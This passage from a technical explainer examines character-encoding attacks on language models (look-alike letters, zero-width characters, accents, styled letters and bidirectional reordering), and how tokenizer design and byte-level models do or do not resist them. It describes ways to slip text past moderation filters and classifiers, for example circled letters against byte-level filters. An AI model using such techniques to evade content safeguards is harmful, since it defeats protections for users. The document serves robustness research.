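| MNLI (entailment) | 31.66% | 85.36% | 0% | 100% |
| RTE (entailment) | 16.78% | 74.13% | 0% | 97.01% |
| AG-News (news topics) | 47.60% | 50.85% | 0% | 98.51% |

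Charmer hardly ever produced [UNK], yet it succeeded more often than TextBugger, which was designed to produce [UNK] and did so more often on every dataset. Part of the gap in success must come from the search, because Charmer tries many more candidates and took about nine times as long per sentence on QNLI.

Charmer also worked against models whose tokenizers have a token for every byte. On QNLI it succeeded on 97.86 per cent of sentences against RoBERTa, and its fast version succeeded on 93.51 per cent against Llama 2-Chat.

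However, a reader would notice these edits. The most common ones, which inserted punctuation such as brackets, commas and dollar signs, look like typing errors. The study shows that a classifier can fail on a sentence made entirely of known tokens, but it did not test hidden characters.

In 2021, Boucher and colleagues fooled RoBERTa without producing any unknown tokens. When the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a chosen one, a single change significantly reduced accuracy. Together, the two studies leave little doubt that encoding attacks would still work if tokenizers produced no unknown tokens.

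### Why a new token starts out empty

Suppose a developer adds the zero-width space to the vocabulary of a trained model. The embedding table gains a row, which the developer might fill with random numbers. The tokenizer now has a token for the character, but the model hasn't been trained on that token.

Training changes that only if the character occurs in the training text. At each step, the training program works out how to adjust every number in the model so that its predictions improve. This adjustment is the gradient. In simplified form, an embedding changes like this:

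new row = old row − η × gradient − η × λ × old row

Here η is the size of the step and λ is the strength of weight decay, a common technique that pulls all the numbers slightly towards zero. A token that is absent from the text has no influence on the prediction through its input embedding, so its gradient is zero and the formula becomes:

new row = (1 − ηλ) × old row

The row stays unchanged unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks it without teaching the model anything about the token. If ηλ were one in 100,000, the row would be about 37 per cent of its original length after 100,000 steps.

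This can also happen to tokens that were in the vocabulary from the start. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets a token, even if it hardly occurs in the model's training text. That token is then under-trained, and its embedding carries little or no meaning.

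The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) confirmed that the token is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models from other developers that reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but did not confirm this for GPT-2 itself. All three models have the same vocabulary entry, so whether it is useful depends on the training text.

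### How researchers find under-trained tokens

Companies rarely publish their training text, so Land and Bartolo looked for evidence in the model's weights. One indicator is the norm, or length, of a token's input embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the embedding has shrunk, or has never moved from a small starting value, the token may have rarely appeared in training.

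Another indicator comes from the output table, which the model uses to score every possible next token. Training lowers the scores of wrong answers at every step. A token that never occurs is always a wrong answer, so the output rows of all such tokens drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of tokens they knew to be unused, and called the result u. For every other row e, they then calculated the cosine distance:

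distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ × ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 when the two rows point in the same direction. This indicator is necessary for models that use one table for both input and output, because every row in that table keeps changing even if its token never occurs.

The indicators rank tokens but give no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would lead the model to repeat a normal token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent.

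Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo, an open model with public training data. The indicators tracked how often each token had occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. When Land and Bartolo tested 49,575 tokens, they found 191 that the model failed to repeat, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2 per cent.

In most models, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The smallest Llama 2 had 20, the smaller Llama 3 had 556, and Google's small Gemma 2B model had 3,161. Zhang and colleagues counted many more in Llama 2 because they used a looser test, and most of the tokens they counted had probably received plenty of training.

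Many confirmed tokens are scraps of usernames or computer code, which are of little use for an encoding attack. But in GPT-2, all the ASCII control characters except the newline appear to be untrained, including the tab and the carriage return. GPT-2 has a byte token for each of them, so a deletion attack would never have produced [UNK]. The model would instead have received the control characters as tokens with essentially meaningless embeddings.

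The other result concerns U+EFC0, a private-use character, to which Unicode deliberately assigns no meaning. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B both have a token for it, and both failed the test. A developer who checked their vocabularies for the character would have found it and could have concluded that there was no problem.

These are clear examples of what Boucher predicted for characters that developers add to a vocabulary. But Land and Bartolo left partial characters out of the prompting test, because a lone byte is not valid text and is hard to put in a prompt. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about byte fallback, which most current models use for rare characters.

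### Are byte tokens under-trained?

The November 2026 study *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* examined this in four open models: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniCPM5-2B and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. The researchers ran the models' tokenizers on 540 MB of public text in 33 languages and counted how often each byte token appeared. They also measured the lengths of the embeddings.

Spare rows in a model's embedding table indicate how long an untrained embedding is. Developers often pad the table to a convenient size, which leaves rows that no text can select. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 such rows, with a typical length of 0.23, compared with a median of 0.93 for its ordinary tokens.

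Exactly 13 of the 256 byte tokens appeared to be untrained in each model, and they were always the same ones: C0, C1 and F5 to FF. These bytes cannot occur in valid UTF-8, so an attacker who sends valid text cannot produce them. C0 and C1 could only begin a needlessly long encoding of an ASCII character, which the standard forbids, and F5 to FF would lead past the last Unicode code point.

Non-ASCII characters are encoded with bytes from 80 to FF, which the study calls high bytes. In Qwen3.8-27B, the legal high bytes that occurred in the text sample had a median length of 1.07, well within the range of trained tokens. The researchers estimated that half of all legal high bytes each occur at least 19 million times per trillion tokens of training text. Byte fallback in these models therefore produces tokens that appeared in their training data.

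Control characters also seem better trained than they were in GPT-2. Eight ASCII control bytes were missing from the sample, but their embeddings had normal trained lengths in three of the four models and lengths between the trained and untrained values in MiniCPM5-2B. The researchers suggest that the training text contained binary or wrongly encoded files. In their sample of code, 39 per cent of the characters that fell back to bytes were control characters from a different range, which typically appear when a file is decoded with the wrong character set. If the training data was similar, the models probably learned these characters mainly from garbled text.

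The bytes F1, F2 and F3 never occurred in the sample either, yet their embeddings in Qwen3.8-27B have lengths between 0.70 and 0.95, which suggests that the model met them in training. They begin characters from U+40000 upwards, a range that is mostly unassigned or reserved for private use. The few characters Unicode defines there are invisible, including a set of "tag" characters whose first byte is F3. The 540 MB sample is tiny compared with a large model's training text, so the weights can contain traces of characters that the sample missed.

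Length is a rough measure, though. For Qwen3.8-27B, estimates of high-byte frequency based on length were within a factor of four of the frequency in the sample, and for MiniMax they nearly matched it. In the other two models, very common tokens have shorter embeddings than moderately common ones, and the method underestimated the frequency of high bytes by a factor of 50 or more. Length can show whether a byte was trained, but not how well a model understands F3.

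How much a model is trained on byte tokens depends on the script and on the model's vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of high-byte tokens in some of the samples.

| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| Chinese (web) | 0.44 | 0.79 | 2.16 |
| Korean | 1.30 | 1.95 | 3.47 |
| Hebrew | 0.22 | 12.3 | 43.9 |
| Amharic | 45.1 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

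Qwen3.8 almost never uses byte fallback for Russian, but nearly half its tokens for Amharic, an Ethiopian language, are single high bytes. Byte fallback also depends heavily on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Qwen3.8 almost never uses it for Hebrew, while MiniCPM5-2B encodes much of the same language byte by byte.

### Familiar bytes in an unfamiliar order

A well-trained byte token has appeared many times in the training data, but it may have appeared in very different contexts. Common characters usually have their own tokens, so high bytes appear mostly as parts of rare characters. The researchers suggest that a byte's embedding may therefore represent something like "the second byte of an uncommon Chinese character".

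They had already encountered this problem when they converted Qwen3.8-27B to read only bytes. The converted model handled ASCII text almost as well as before, but its performance on Chinese recovered only after training on a few hundred million more bytes, even though the individual byte tokens had been in use all along. The model had learned the common Chinese characters as whole tokens and had to learn which bytes make up each one.

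A hidden character causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. UTF-8 stores the zero-width space as three bytes, E2 80 8B. If a tokenizer has no token for it, "technology" with a zero-width space after the "e" might become "te", three byte tokens, and one or more pieces for "chnology". The training data may contain each of these tokens millions of times but never in this order.

Representing a character as bytes does not in itself prevent a model from learning it. An Amharic letter always has the same bytes in the same order, so a model can learn the sequence if its training text contains enough Amharic. The study did not test how well the models read Amharic, but it notes that the language is at a disadvantage because its byte embeddings are also used for rare Chinese characters, emoji and the remains of old symbol fonts, and received most of their training from other scripts.

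With look-alike letters, by contrast, the token is thoroughly trained but belongs to another language. Qwen3.8's low fallback rate for Russian means its vocabulary covers the Cyrillic alphabet almost completely. When someone writes "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, the model is likely to receive a token it learned from a lot of Russian text. More Russian training would teach it more about how the letter is used in Russian words, but little about its resemblance to a Latin a. Adding characters to the vocabulary doesn't help here, because the vocabulary already includes the Cyrillic а.

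This narrows Boucher's third premise, that new tokens would still do harm because they differ from what was common in the model's training data. For individual tokens, the premise is right about GPT-2's control characters and wrong about nearly all the byte tokens in the four newer models. For sequences of tokens, it remains plausible in both cases, and RoBERTa's failures are evidence for it. An attacker can use an ordinary word with something unusual inside it, and does not need a token that was absent from the training data.

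### Why a split word stays split

In the best case for this fix, the developer gives the zero-width space its own token and trains the model on a lot of text that contains it. The tokenizer no longer turns the character into [UNK] or a series of bytes, and the new token's embedding is as good as any other.

Giving every character a token should help a great deal when the hidden character falls between two words. The words on both sides keep their usual tokens, and the model can learn that the character between them means very little. Boucher's suggestion of adding invisible characters to the vocabulary makes the most sense in this case.

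Even if the zero-width space has its own token, the tokenizer still cannot produce the normal token for "technology" when that character is inside the word. BPE joins only neighbouring pieces, and the new token stands between "te" and "chnology". A better embedding for the zero-width space changes how the model represents that character, but it doesn't change the pieces on either side.

The model could learn to rejoin the pieces if it had seen many words split this way, but ordinary text contains few examples. A zero-width space normally marks where a line may break, and scripts such as Khmer, which don't put visible spaces between words, use it to separate them. A model that had learned the character from such text would have good reason to treat it as the end of a word, which would be wrong for "te" and "chnology". More training on similar text would reinforce the mistake.

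Hardly any character is more common in training text than the ordinary space, which makes it a useful comparison. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put a trained spelling corrector in front of BERT and attacked the combination with Charmer. One edit replaced a letter of "charming" with a space, and the corrector changed the resulting "ch rming" to "cold running". It also changed "asto nding" to "also nothing". These words were harder to repair than a word with a hidden character, because they had also lost a letter. But the corrector evidently treated the two halves as separate words, even though the space is a familiar character.

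A well-trained backspace token does not undo a deletion attack either. The model would have to learn to ignore the letter before each backspace, and training text that people wrote for other people rarely contains examples of this.

A developer might think of adding the damaged words themselves to the vocabulary, but there are far too many. "Technology" has ten letters and therefore nine gaps between them. If each gap can be empty or contain one of the three invisible characters from the 2021 experiments, the number of versions of the word is:

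4⁹ = 262,144

Qwen3.8's vocabulary has 248,077 tokens in use. Listing every variant of one English word with at most one hidden character in each gap between letters would take more tokens than that, and an attacker could still get around the list by putting two hidden characters in the same gap.

### The cost of byte tokens

Byte tokens also create a problem in the model's output. A model reads and writes with the same vocabulary, so if the vocabulary includes parts of characters, the model can output parts of characters. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that any vocabulary containing a token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself can produce invalid UTF-8.

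A model can output invalid text because it can produce any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary, including the invalid token alone. Leaving out the 13 impossible bytes would not help, because every high byte is invalid on its own. A developer could avoid the problem by building the vocabulary from whole characters, but the vocabulary would then need thousands of basic entries instead of 256, and any character left out would again be unknown.

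The theorem establishes that malformed output is possible, without saying how often it happens. The more common trouble may be with output that is perfectly valid. The Hindi and Sanskrit letter अ consists of the bytes E0 A4 85, and cl100k_base, a tokenizer from OpenAI, splits it into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85. Chat services usually display text while the model is still writing. If the server decodes each token as soon as it arrives, neither token is a complete character, and the user gets error symbols. If it waits for both, the user gets the letter. In symbols:

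decode(E0 A4) + decode(85) ≠ decode(E0 A4 85)

Firestone and colleagues found that this mistake had affected four programs that developers use to run language models: Hugging Face's TGI, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang. A user reported it to TGI's developers in 2023, and the fix spread from there to the other three.

A server can prevent the error by holding back bytes until they form a complete character, but this does not help if the model never generates the missing byte. The software must then stop with an error, drop the fragment or replace it. A tokenizer has the same options when a character is outside its vocabulary. Most software substitutes U+FFFD, the replacement character, usually drawn as a question mark in a black diamond. Like [UNK], it is the same symbol whatever it replaces.

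## Do models without a vocabulary escape?

Byte fallback adds 256 spare tokens to the learned vocabulary, whereas a dictionary-free model has no learned vocabulary. It reads all text as a series of bytes or code points, so no character can be missing and no word has its own token for an attacker to break. Boucher still expected a similar loss in performance, because the altered text would differ from most of the model's training text.

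### How ByT5 reads bytes

In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) removed the tokenizer from Google's multilingual model mT5 and changed as little else as they could. The software encodes the text as UTF-8 and passes each byte to the model, which looks it up in a table of 259 embeddings. Of these, 256 represent the possible byte values, one represents padding, one marks the end of the text, and one is an unknown token that the designers kept by convention but the model never uses.

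In most language models, a common word's embedding already contains a good deal of information about its meaning. A byte's embedding cannot, because the byte 61 occurs in "paypal", "cat" and thousands of other words. ByT5 has to identify each word from the sequence of bytes, and it has extra layers to do this. Vocabulary tables take up 66 per cent of the parameters in mT5 Base, compared with 0.1 per cent in ByT5 Base. Xue and colleagues used the freed parameters in the layers, and made the encoder, which processes the input, three times as deep as the decoder, which produces the output.

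The main drawback is longer sequences. mT5's tokenizer averages 4.1 bytes per token, so ByT5 processes about four times as many units for the same text. On XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, ByT5 ran 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5.

### How CANINE reads code points

*CANINE* (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021), another model from Google, uses code points instead of bytes. This keeps the input shorter, because a Chinese character is three bytes but only one code point. However, Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, and a table with 768 numbers for each would contain about 856 million numbers, more than many complete models had at the time.

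CANINE avoids this with hash functions, which turn any number into a row number in a smaller table. It has eight tables of about 16,000 rows, and each row contains 96 numbers. For a code point x, the model looks up one row in each table and joins the eight rows end to end:

embedding of x = E₁[h₁(x)] ⊕ E₂[h₂(x)] ⊕ … ⊕ E₈[h₈(x)]

Here Eₖ is a table, hₖ is its hash function and ⊕ means "join". The result has 768 numbers, and the eight tables together contain only about 12 million numbers. Many characters share a row in any one table, but two characters almost never share a row in all eight.

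A character that never occurred in training therefore still gets its own embedding. About nine of Unicode's assigned characters share each row used to build it, so some of those other characters may have trained the row, but that training has nothing to do with the new character. CANINE avoids both [UNK] and the untouched row of an under-trained token, but it represents the new character with pieces learned for other characters.

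After the lookup, a first layer updates each character's vector using the others in its block of 128. The model then compresses every four positions into one, so 2,048 characters become 512 positions, which go through a 12-layer transformer like BERT's. An inserted character shifts everything after it by one place, which changes the letters in each later group of four. The shift is probably harmless in itself, because a word in ordinary text can begin anywhere in a group.

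### "paypal" without a vocabulary

ByT5 receives "paypal" as the six bytes 70 61 79 70 61 6C. If the first "a" is replaced with a Cyrillic "а", the first 61 becomes D0 B0. Neither byte is unknown, and the pair is one of the most common in Russian text. But it will rarely have appeared between a Latin "p" and "y" in the model's training data.

CANINE receives six numbers both times, and only the second changes, from 97 to 1072. The hash functions don't use a character's shape, so before training, the Cyrillic letter's embedding is no closer to the Latin a's than a Chinese character's is. Any similarity has to come from training, and little in Russian or English text would produce one.

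Both models do keep the rest of the word. A WordPiece tokenizer without the Cyrillic letter would lose all of "paypal", while ByT5 loses one byte out of six. A hidden character does less damage for the same reason. ByT5 always builds "technology" from its letters, so there is no whole-word token for a zero-width space to split. The space adds three bytes, but all ten letters are still there in the right order. A model that has learned to read misspelled words might be able to read this one too.

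### Typing errors

Xue and colleagues tested this ability with five kinds of noise on XNLI. In one comparison, they added the noise both when training the models on the task and when testing them. In the other, they added it only at test time, which is harder and closer to an attack because the models had not been trained on the noise. Without noise, mT5 answered 81.1 per cent correctly and ByT5 79.7 per cent. The table gives the percentage points each model lost.

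| Noise | mT5, no practice | ByT5, no practice | mT5, with practice | ByT5, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each character has a 10% chance of disappearing | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Each character has a 20% chance of repeating | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Capitals with a space around each letter | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

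ByT5 lost less in every case. Training on spaced capitals also helped it far more than mT5, which barely improved. ByT5 had this advantage even though it trained on about a quarter as much text as mT5.

Capitalizing a word changes the byte for every letter. "PAYPAL" is 50 41 59 50 41 4C, which has no byte in common with "paypal", yet ByT5 lost only 1.7 points on text in capitals. Ordinary text contains so many capitals that the model had learned which bytes correspond. A byte-level model can evidently handle a complete change of bytes if the change is common in its training data.

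None of the five kinds of noise involved hidden characters or letters from another alphabet, though. The noise was also placed at random, whereas an attacker would look for the places where it does the most harm.

### Fourteen tokenizers in otherwise identical models

Besides taking different input, ByT5 has a deeper encoder than mT5 and a different training task. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the tokenizer by training 14 new models that were alike except for their tokenizers. Each used the tokenizer of an existing model, so "ByT5" in their results means a new model that reads bytes as ByT5 does.

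Every model had about 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained on about 100 billion tokens. English made up 40 billion of these, and Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi made up 15 billion each. The models also shared starting values, so a token that appeared in two vocabularies began with the same embedding in both models.

The benchmark uses deliberately easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated 40 of them into the other four languages and then altered them in ways that real users might, for example with misspellings, missing accents or the wrong keyboard. With extra questions on mathematics and science, there are 4,941 examples. The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

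drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 English tokens, had the smallest average drop, at 17 per cent. ByT5's was 22 per cent, the same as the large-vocabulary tokenizers of XGLM, BLOOM and Comma. The average was 24 per cent and the largest drop was 27. Altıntaş and colleagues describe both TokenMonster and ByT5 as substantially more robust than standard subword methods, but for ByT5 this holds only for some kinds of change.

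ByT5 did best on small mistakes. Its drop for English spelling and grammar errors was 4 per cent, compared with an average of 11. For noise in the other languages it was 18 per cent, the joint lowest. In the paper's example, "doctor" is mistyped as "doctro". The Llama-3.2 tokenizer replaces the single token for "doctor" with the three fragments "do", "ct" and "ro", whereas ByT5 receives the same six letters with the last two swapped.

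But the most robust tokenizer, TokenMonster, has a vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it represents the same word in fewer ways. For instance, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster treats them as one. If that explanation is right, representing words consistently matters more than removing the vocabulary.

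The relative drop also flatters models that started from a lower score. ByT5 answered 80 per cent of the original questions correctly and TokenMonster 76 per cent, the two lowest scores, compared with 87 per cent for Llama-3.2. A rough estimate of accuracy on altered questions is:

ByT5: 0.80 × (1 − 0.22) = 0.62

TokenMonster: 0.76 × (1 − 0.17) = 0.63

Llama-3.2: 0.87 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.64

These averages cover different mixes of questions, so the small differences mean little, but the robust tokenizers evidently did not produce more right answers overall. The drop is still the better measure of security because it shows how much an attacker can gain by altering a text. A developer choosing a model would also want to know its overall accuracy.

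The same problem affects another way of getting rid of tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues tried a 2025 algorithm that computes the exact probability of each next byte from a trained model's token probabilities, with no new training. In Gemma-2, it cut the average drop in accuracy from 26 to 17 per cent. But accuracy on the original questions fell from 86 to 65 per cent, so the converted model probably got fewer of the altered questions right than before.

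### Look-alikes and zero-width characters

Three of the tests in *TokSuite* are close to encoding attacks. One replaced English letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and two put zero-width characters into Farsi and Chinese. A fourth used styled letters, such as circled or full-width ones, which readers notice but can easily read. The table gives the relative drop, in per cent, for ten of the tokenizers. A negative number means the model did better on the altered questions.

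| Tokenizer | Treatment of unusual characters | Look-alikes, English | Zero-width, Farsi | Zero-width, Chinese | Styled letters, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | Bytes only | 6 | 32 | −11 | 58 |
| mBERT | [UNK], after cleaning | 8 | 9 | 0 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Falls back to bytes | 13 | 23 | 13 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2 | Falls back to bytes | 12 | 30 | 3 | 67 |
| Qwen-3 | Falls back to bytes | 11 | 38 | 11 | 63 |
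| Gemma-2 | Falls back to bytes | 15 | 27 | 3 | 62 |
| Phi-3 | Falls back to bytes | 3 | 21 | −6 | 62 |
| Comma | Falls back to bytes | 5 | 32 | −7 | 67 |
| TokenMonster | Ignores unknown characters | 9 | 18 | −6 | 60 |
| XGLM | Converts to standard forms first | 3 | 19 | 3 | 9 |
| Average of all 14 | – | 11 | 24 | −1 | 59 |

With look-alike characters, ByT5 beat the average but not Phi-3, XGLM or Comma. It was only slightly ahead of mBERT, which can emit [UNK]. The benchmark has 1,180 English examples for 42 kinds of change, an average of 28 per kind, so the gap between ByT5 and mBERT is less than one question. The drops are small for every model, which suggests that the test changed few letters, whereas an attacker could change more.

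When zero-width characters were inserted into Farsi text, mBERT had the smallest drop of any model, even though it is the one that still uses an unknown token, while ByT5 had one of the largest. mBERT did well because BERT's cleaning step deletes zero-width characters. In Chinese, its drop was exactly zero, as expected if the tokenizer removed everything the test had inserted. ByT5's tokenizer instead passes all three bytes of every zero-width character to the model, which then has to handle them.

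Farsi is a hard case because ordinary Farsi text uses the zero-width non-joiner, a hidden character that controls whether neighbouring letters connect. Models trained on Farsi have learned this character, and Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that misplaced non-joiners disrupt both spacing and letter joining. Having learned the character gave the models little protection and may have made matters worse. Readers could also see some of these changes, because letters that should connect would appear apart.

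In Chinese, hidden characters did almost no harm on average. Chinese tokens are short, often a single character, so an inserted character has fewer long tokens to break. ByT5's apparent improvement of 11 per cent is probably due to chance, because it amounts to only two or three questions on an average-sized test.

### Styled letters

Styled letters severely harmed nearly every model. ByT5's average drop of 58 per cent was the second smallest, but close to the 60 per cent for GPT-2's tokenizer and 67 per cent for mBERT's. With circled and other enclosed letters, ByT5's drop was 73 per cent. It had answered 90 per cent of the original English questions correctly, so that drop would take it to about 24 per cent, no better than guessing among four answers.

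Full-width letters show why reading bytes does not help. Written in these letters, "ｐａｙｐａｌ" is 18 bytes long:

EF BD 90 EF BD 81 EF BD 99 EF BD 90 EF BD 81 EF BD 8C

None of the six original bytes is left, but a simple rule recovers them. The third byte of each full-width letter is the plain letter's byte plus 20 in hexadecimal, so 61 becomes 81. Capitalising a plain letter is just as simple, and subtracts 20 instead. Yet ByT5's drop was 6 per cent for capitalised text and 54 per cent for full-width text. The model can learn either rule, but only if its training text has enough examples, and English pages rarely use full-width letters.

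Preserving the bytes does not always protect a model either. When the test put a space between all the letters, ByT5 still received every letter in order, and the only added character was the most common one in text. Its drop was 69 per cent, compared with an average of 64. A byte-level model can handle an occasional extra character, but a sentence with one between all the letters is too different from anything it has learned.

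XGLM's drop was only 9 per cent. Its tokenizer has a vocabulary of 256,008 tokens, but it first applies NFKC, a Unicode procedure that converts full-width, circled and other styled letters into plain ones. The largest gain in any of these four tests therefore came from a step before tokenization, not from the size of the vocabulary.

### ByT5 had less text

ByT5 was at a disadvantage in the experiment because it trained on far less text than the other models. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, but ByT5's tokens are single bytes.

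| Model | Text seen in training (GB) |
|---|---|
| ByT5 | 100 |
| TokenMonster | 216 |
| GPT-2 | 264 |
| mBERT | 446 |
| Llama-3.2 | 452 |
| XGLM | 477 |

Altıntaş and colleagues chose this method because it reflects common practice, and because training every model on the same text would have required different numbers of steps. The method probably explains part of ByT5's low score on the original questions. It may also have hidden some of the benefit of byte-level input, because ByT5 trained on less text, so rare characters had fewer chances to appear. But ByT5 used more computation per word, since an English word averages 4.40 tokens in ByT5 and 1.15 in mBERT.

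The team retrained four models, Llama-3.2, Gemma-2, Comma and Qwen-3, on identical text to check whether the method had distorted the results. Their average drop was 24 per cent, much the same as before. Comma trained on about 170 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and its drop rose from 22 to 24 per cent. This is good evidence that more text does little for the robustness of subword models of this size.

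ByT5 was not among the four, and it had the most to gain. It would need about four and a half times as much training to process as much text as Llama-3.2 did. Comma's result comes from a much smaller increase in training and a different kind of tokenizer, so it is still unknown whether a fully trained ByT5 would resist hidden characters better.

### Newer byte-level models

Newer designs try to avoid ByT5's long sequences by grouping bytes into chunks of varying length, which the main part of the model processes as units. The model learns where to put the boundaries. Altıntaş and colleagues tested the developers' releases of two such designs from 2025, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and Bolmo.

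BLT's drop was 6 per cent for English noise, 23 per cent for noise in the other languages and 61 per cent for Unicode styling. The average drop for Unicode styling across 20 released models, most of them with ordinary tokenizers, was 46 per cent. Bolmo comes in two sizes, both trained on English. For English noise, the smaller one dropped 23 per cent, more than any of the 14 matched models, and the larger one dropped 11 per cent.

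Bolmo did better with Unicode styling, where the drops were 28 and 41 per cent. The smaller model had answered only 65 per cent of the original English questions correctly, so its score had less room to drop. But the larger one had answered 90 per cent correctly, and its result looks like an improvement over ByT5's 53 per cent on the same broad category. Bytes alone can't explain these results, because the models differ in training data and size as well as in how they process text.

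Altıntaş and colleagues call the learned chunks "essentially a learned form of tokenization". A hidden character can move a chunk boundary, much as it can change how a tokenizer splits a word, and the model learned its boundaries from text that seldom contains them. The designers used chunks to make byte-level models faster, but may have brought back part of the weakness that ByT5 had removed.

### Five accents against CANINE

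*TokSuite* altered its questions in plausible ways but didn't search for the most harmful alterations. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) did search for them in *When Vision Fails*. They mainly targeted systems that read text as an image, but they also ran the search against a dictionary-free model, a version of CANINE that answers questions about a passage.

The attack uses combining marks, code points that add an accent to the letter before them, whether or not the result appears in any real spelling. The researchers placed the marks with the same kind of automated search as in *Bad Characters*, allowed up to five per text, and generated 500 examples for each limit.

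They scored the answers with F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model gave. If the reference is "River Thames" and the model answers "Thames", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the usual 0-to-100 scale. CANINE's average F1 was 67.6 on unaltered text and 5.0 after the search added five marks.

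This result shows that a model can have an embedding for every code point and still fail. Similar embeddings for characters that look similar would be a real defence. Boucher and colleagues describe models like CANINE as having them, but CANINE's hash functions do not produce them, and the result suggests that training did not either.

CANINE's fall from 67.6 to 5.0 may overstate the damage. The paper does not specify whether the accent marks went into the question, the passage or both. If they went into the passage, the search could have put accents on the answer. CANINE might then have found the right words and copied them with their accents, and the scoring would have counted them as wrong.

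Accents are also visible, more like a strange misspelling than a zero-width space, so the experiment doesn't directly test invisible changes. In a survey of 194 people, between 93.3 and 97.9 per cent correctly retyped short sentences with such marks, so most readers would see the marks and still understand the text. That is still a problem for a moderation filter, because an abusive comment can get past it and reach its target.

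### How similar is the harm?

The CANINE experiment could not test whether the effect is "similar", because it had no model with a vocabulary for comparison. *TokSuite* included such models and tested them on English text with added accents. ByT5's performance dropped by 61 per cent, compared with 52 for GPT-2 and 64 for mBERT, and the average drop was 60. Boucher's prediction looks right for this kind of change.

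A test with emoji compares bytes and [UNK] even more directly. Altıntaş and colleagues replaced words with emoji, such as "Japan" with the Japanese flag. The mBERT and XGLM tokenizers turn the flag into unknown tokens, which removes all information about the country, while ByT5 receives all eight of the flag's bytes. Yet performance dropped by 29 per cent for mBERT, 33 for XGLM and 32 for ByT5.

The bytes contained the information that [UNK] had destroyed, but ByT5 had not learned what they meant. Aya, whose vocabulary has a single token for the flag, dropped by only 11 per cent. BLOOM, Llama-3.2 and TokenMonster, which break the flag into bytes but otherwise have ordinary vocabularies, were in between, with drops of 20 to 25 per cent. This is one small test, and the emoji were visible, but it supports Boucher's explanation that input outside a model's usual training data does harm however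 the model represents it.

That reason also explains why the prediction goes too far for small changes. A sentence with one wrong letter is close to ordinary training data for a model that reads letters, and ByT5 handled typing errors clearly better than most subword models did. The same should be true of a single look-alike or hidden character in a long word, but the look-alike test was too small to confirm this and the Farsi test is evidence against it. None of these studies measured attention, so they don't show whether the harm arises in the way Boucher expected.

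Reading bytes helps most with accidental mistakes, but an attacker chooses which change to make and can use circled letters to get past a byte-level filter.

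## Why does reordered text survive any tokenizer?

A byte-level model handles circled letters poorly because they were rare in its training data, so more training might help. A reordering attack instead stores ordinary letters in the wrong order and uses a control character to display them in the right one. Boucher's fourth premise is that this works even on a tokenizer that has properly learned every control character.

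### How a computer chooses the display order

Computers store text in the order people read it, which Unicode calls logical order. English appears on screen from left to right. In Hebrew or Arabic, the first letter in memory appears on the right. But digits run from left to right even in these scripts, so an Arabic sentence with a price in the middle changes direction twice.

The bidirectional algorithm, a set of rules specified by the Unicode Consortium (2025), determines the order in which characters are displayed. Every character has a type. Letters have a strong direction, digits have a weak one, and spaces and most punctuation marks are neutral and usually take the direction of their neighbours. The algorithm uses these types to give each character a level, which is even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text. To display a line, the program starts at the highest level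 and reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or above. It repeats this at each lower level, down to and including the lowest odd level.

The specification's examples use capitals to represent right-to-left letters. In "car means CAR." the three capitals are on level 1 and everything else is on level 0, so the line appears as "car means RAC."

The automatic rules sometimes put punctuation in the wrong place. If an English sentence quotes the Hebrew for "I NEED WATER!", the exclamation mark falls between Hebrew letters and English punctuation. The rules give it the direction of the English sentence, so it appears on the right, next to the first Hebrew word instead of the last. The writer can fix this by adding an invisible right-to-left mark after the exclamation mark.

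Unicode has twelve direction controls, all of which remain in the version 18 specification. The two most powerful are the overrides. *How to use Unicode controls for bidi text*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, says the right-to-left override makes a program display characters in memory order, starting from the right. Legitimate uses are rare; one is displaying part numbers that mix English letters, Hebrew letters and digits. The Unicode Consortium advises writers to avoid overrides wherever possible because of security concerns. Scammers have used them to disguise the file extensions of malware.

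### Account 1234

In the translation example from 2021, the stored sentence is "Send money to account", a right-to-left override, and the digits 4321. The algorithm handles it as follows:

1. The first letter, S, runs from left to right, so the sentence as a whole is on level 0.
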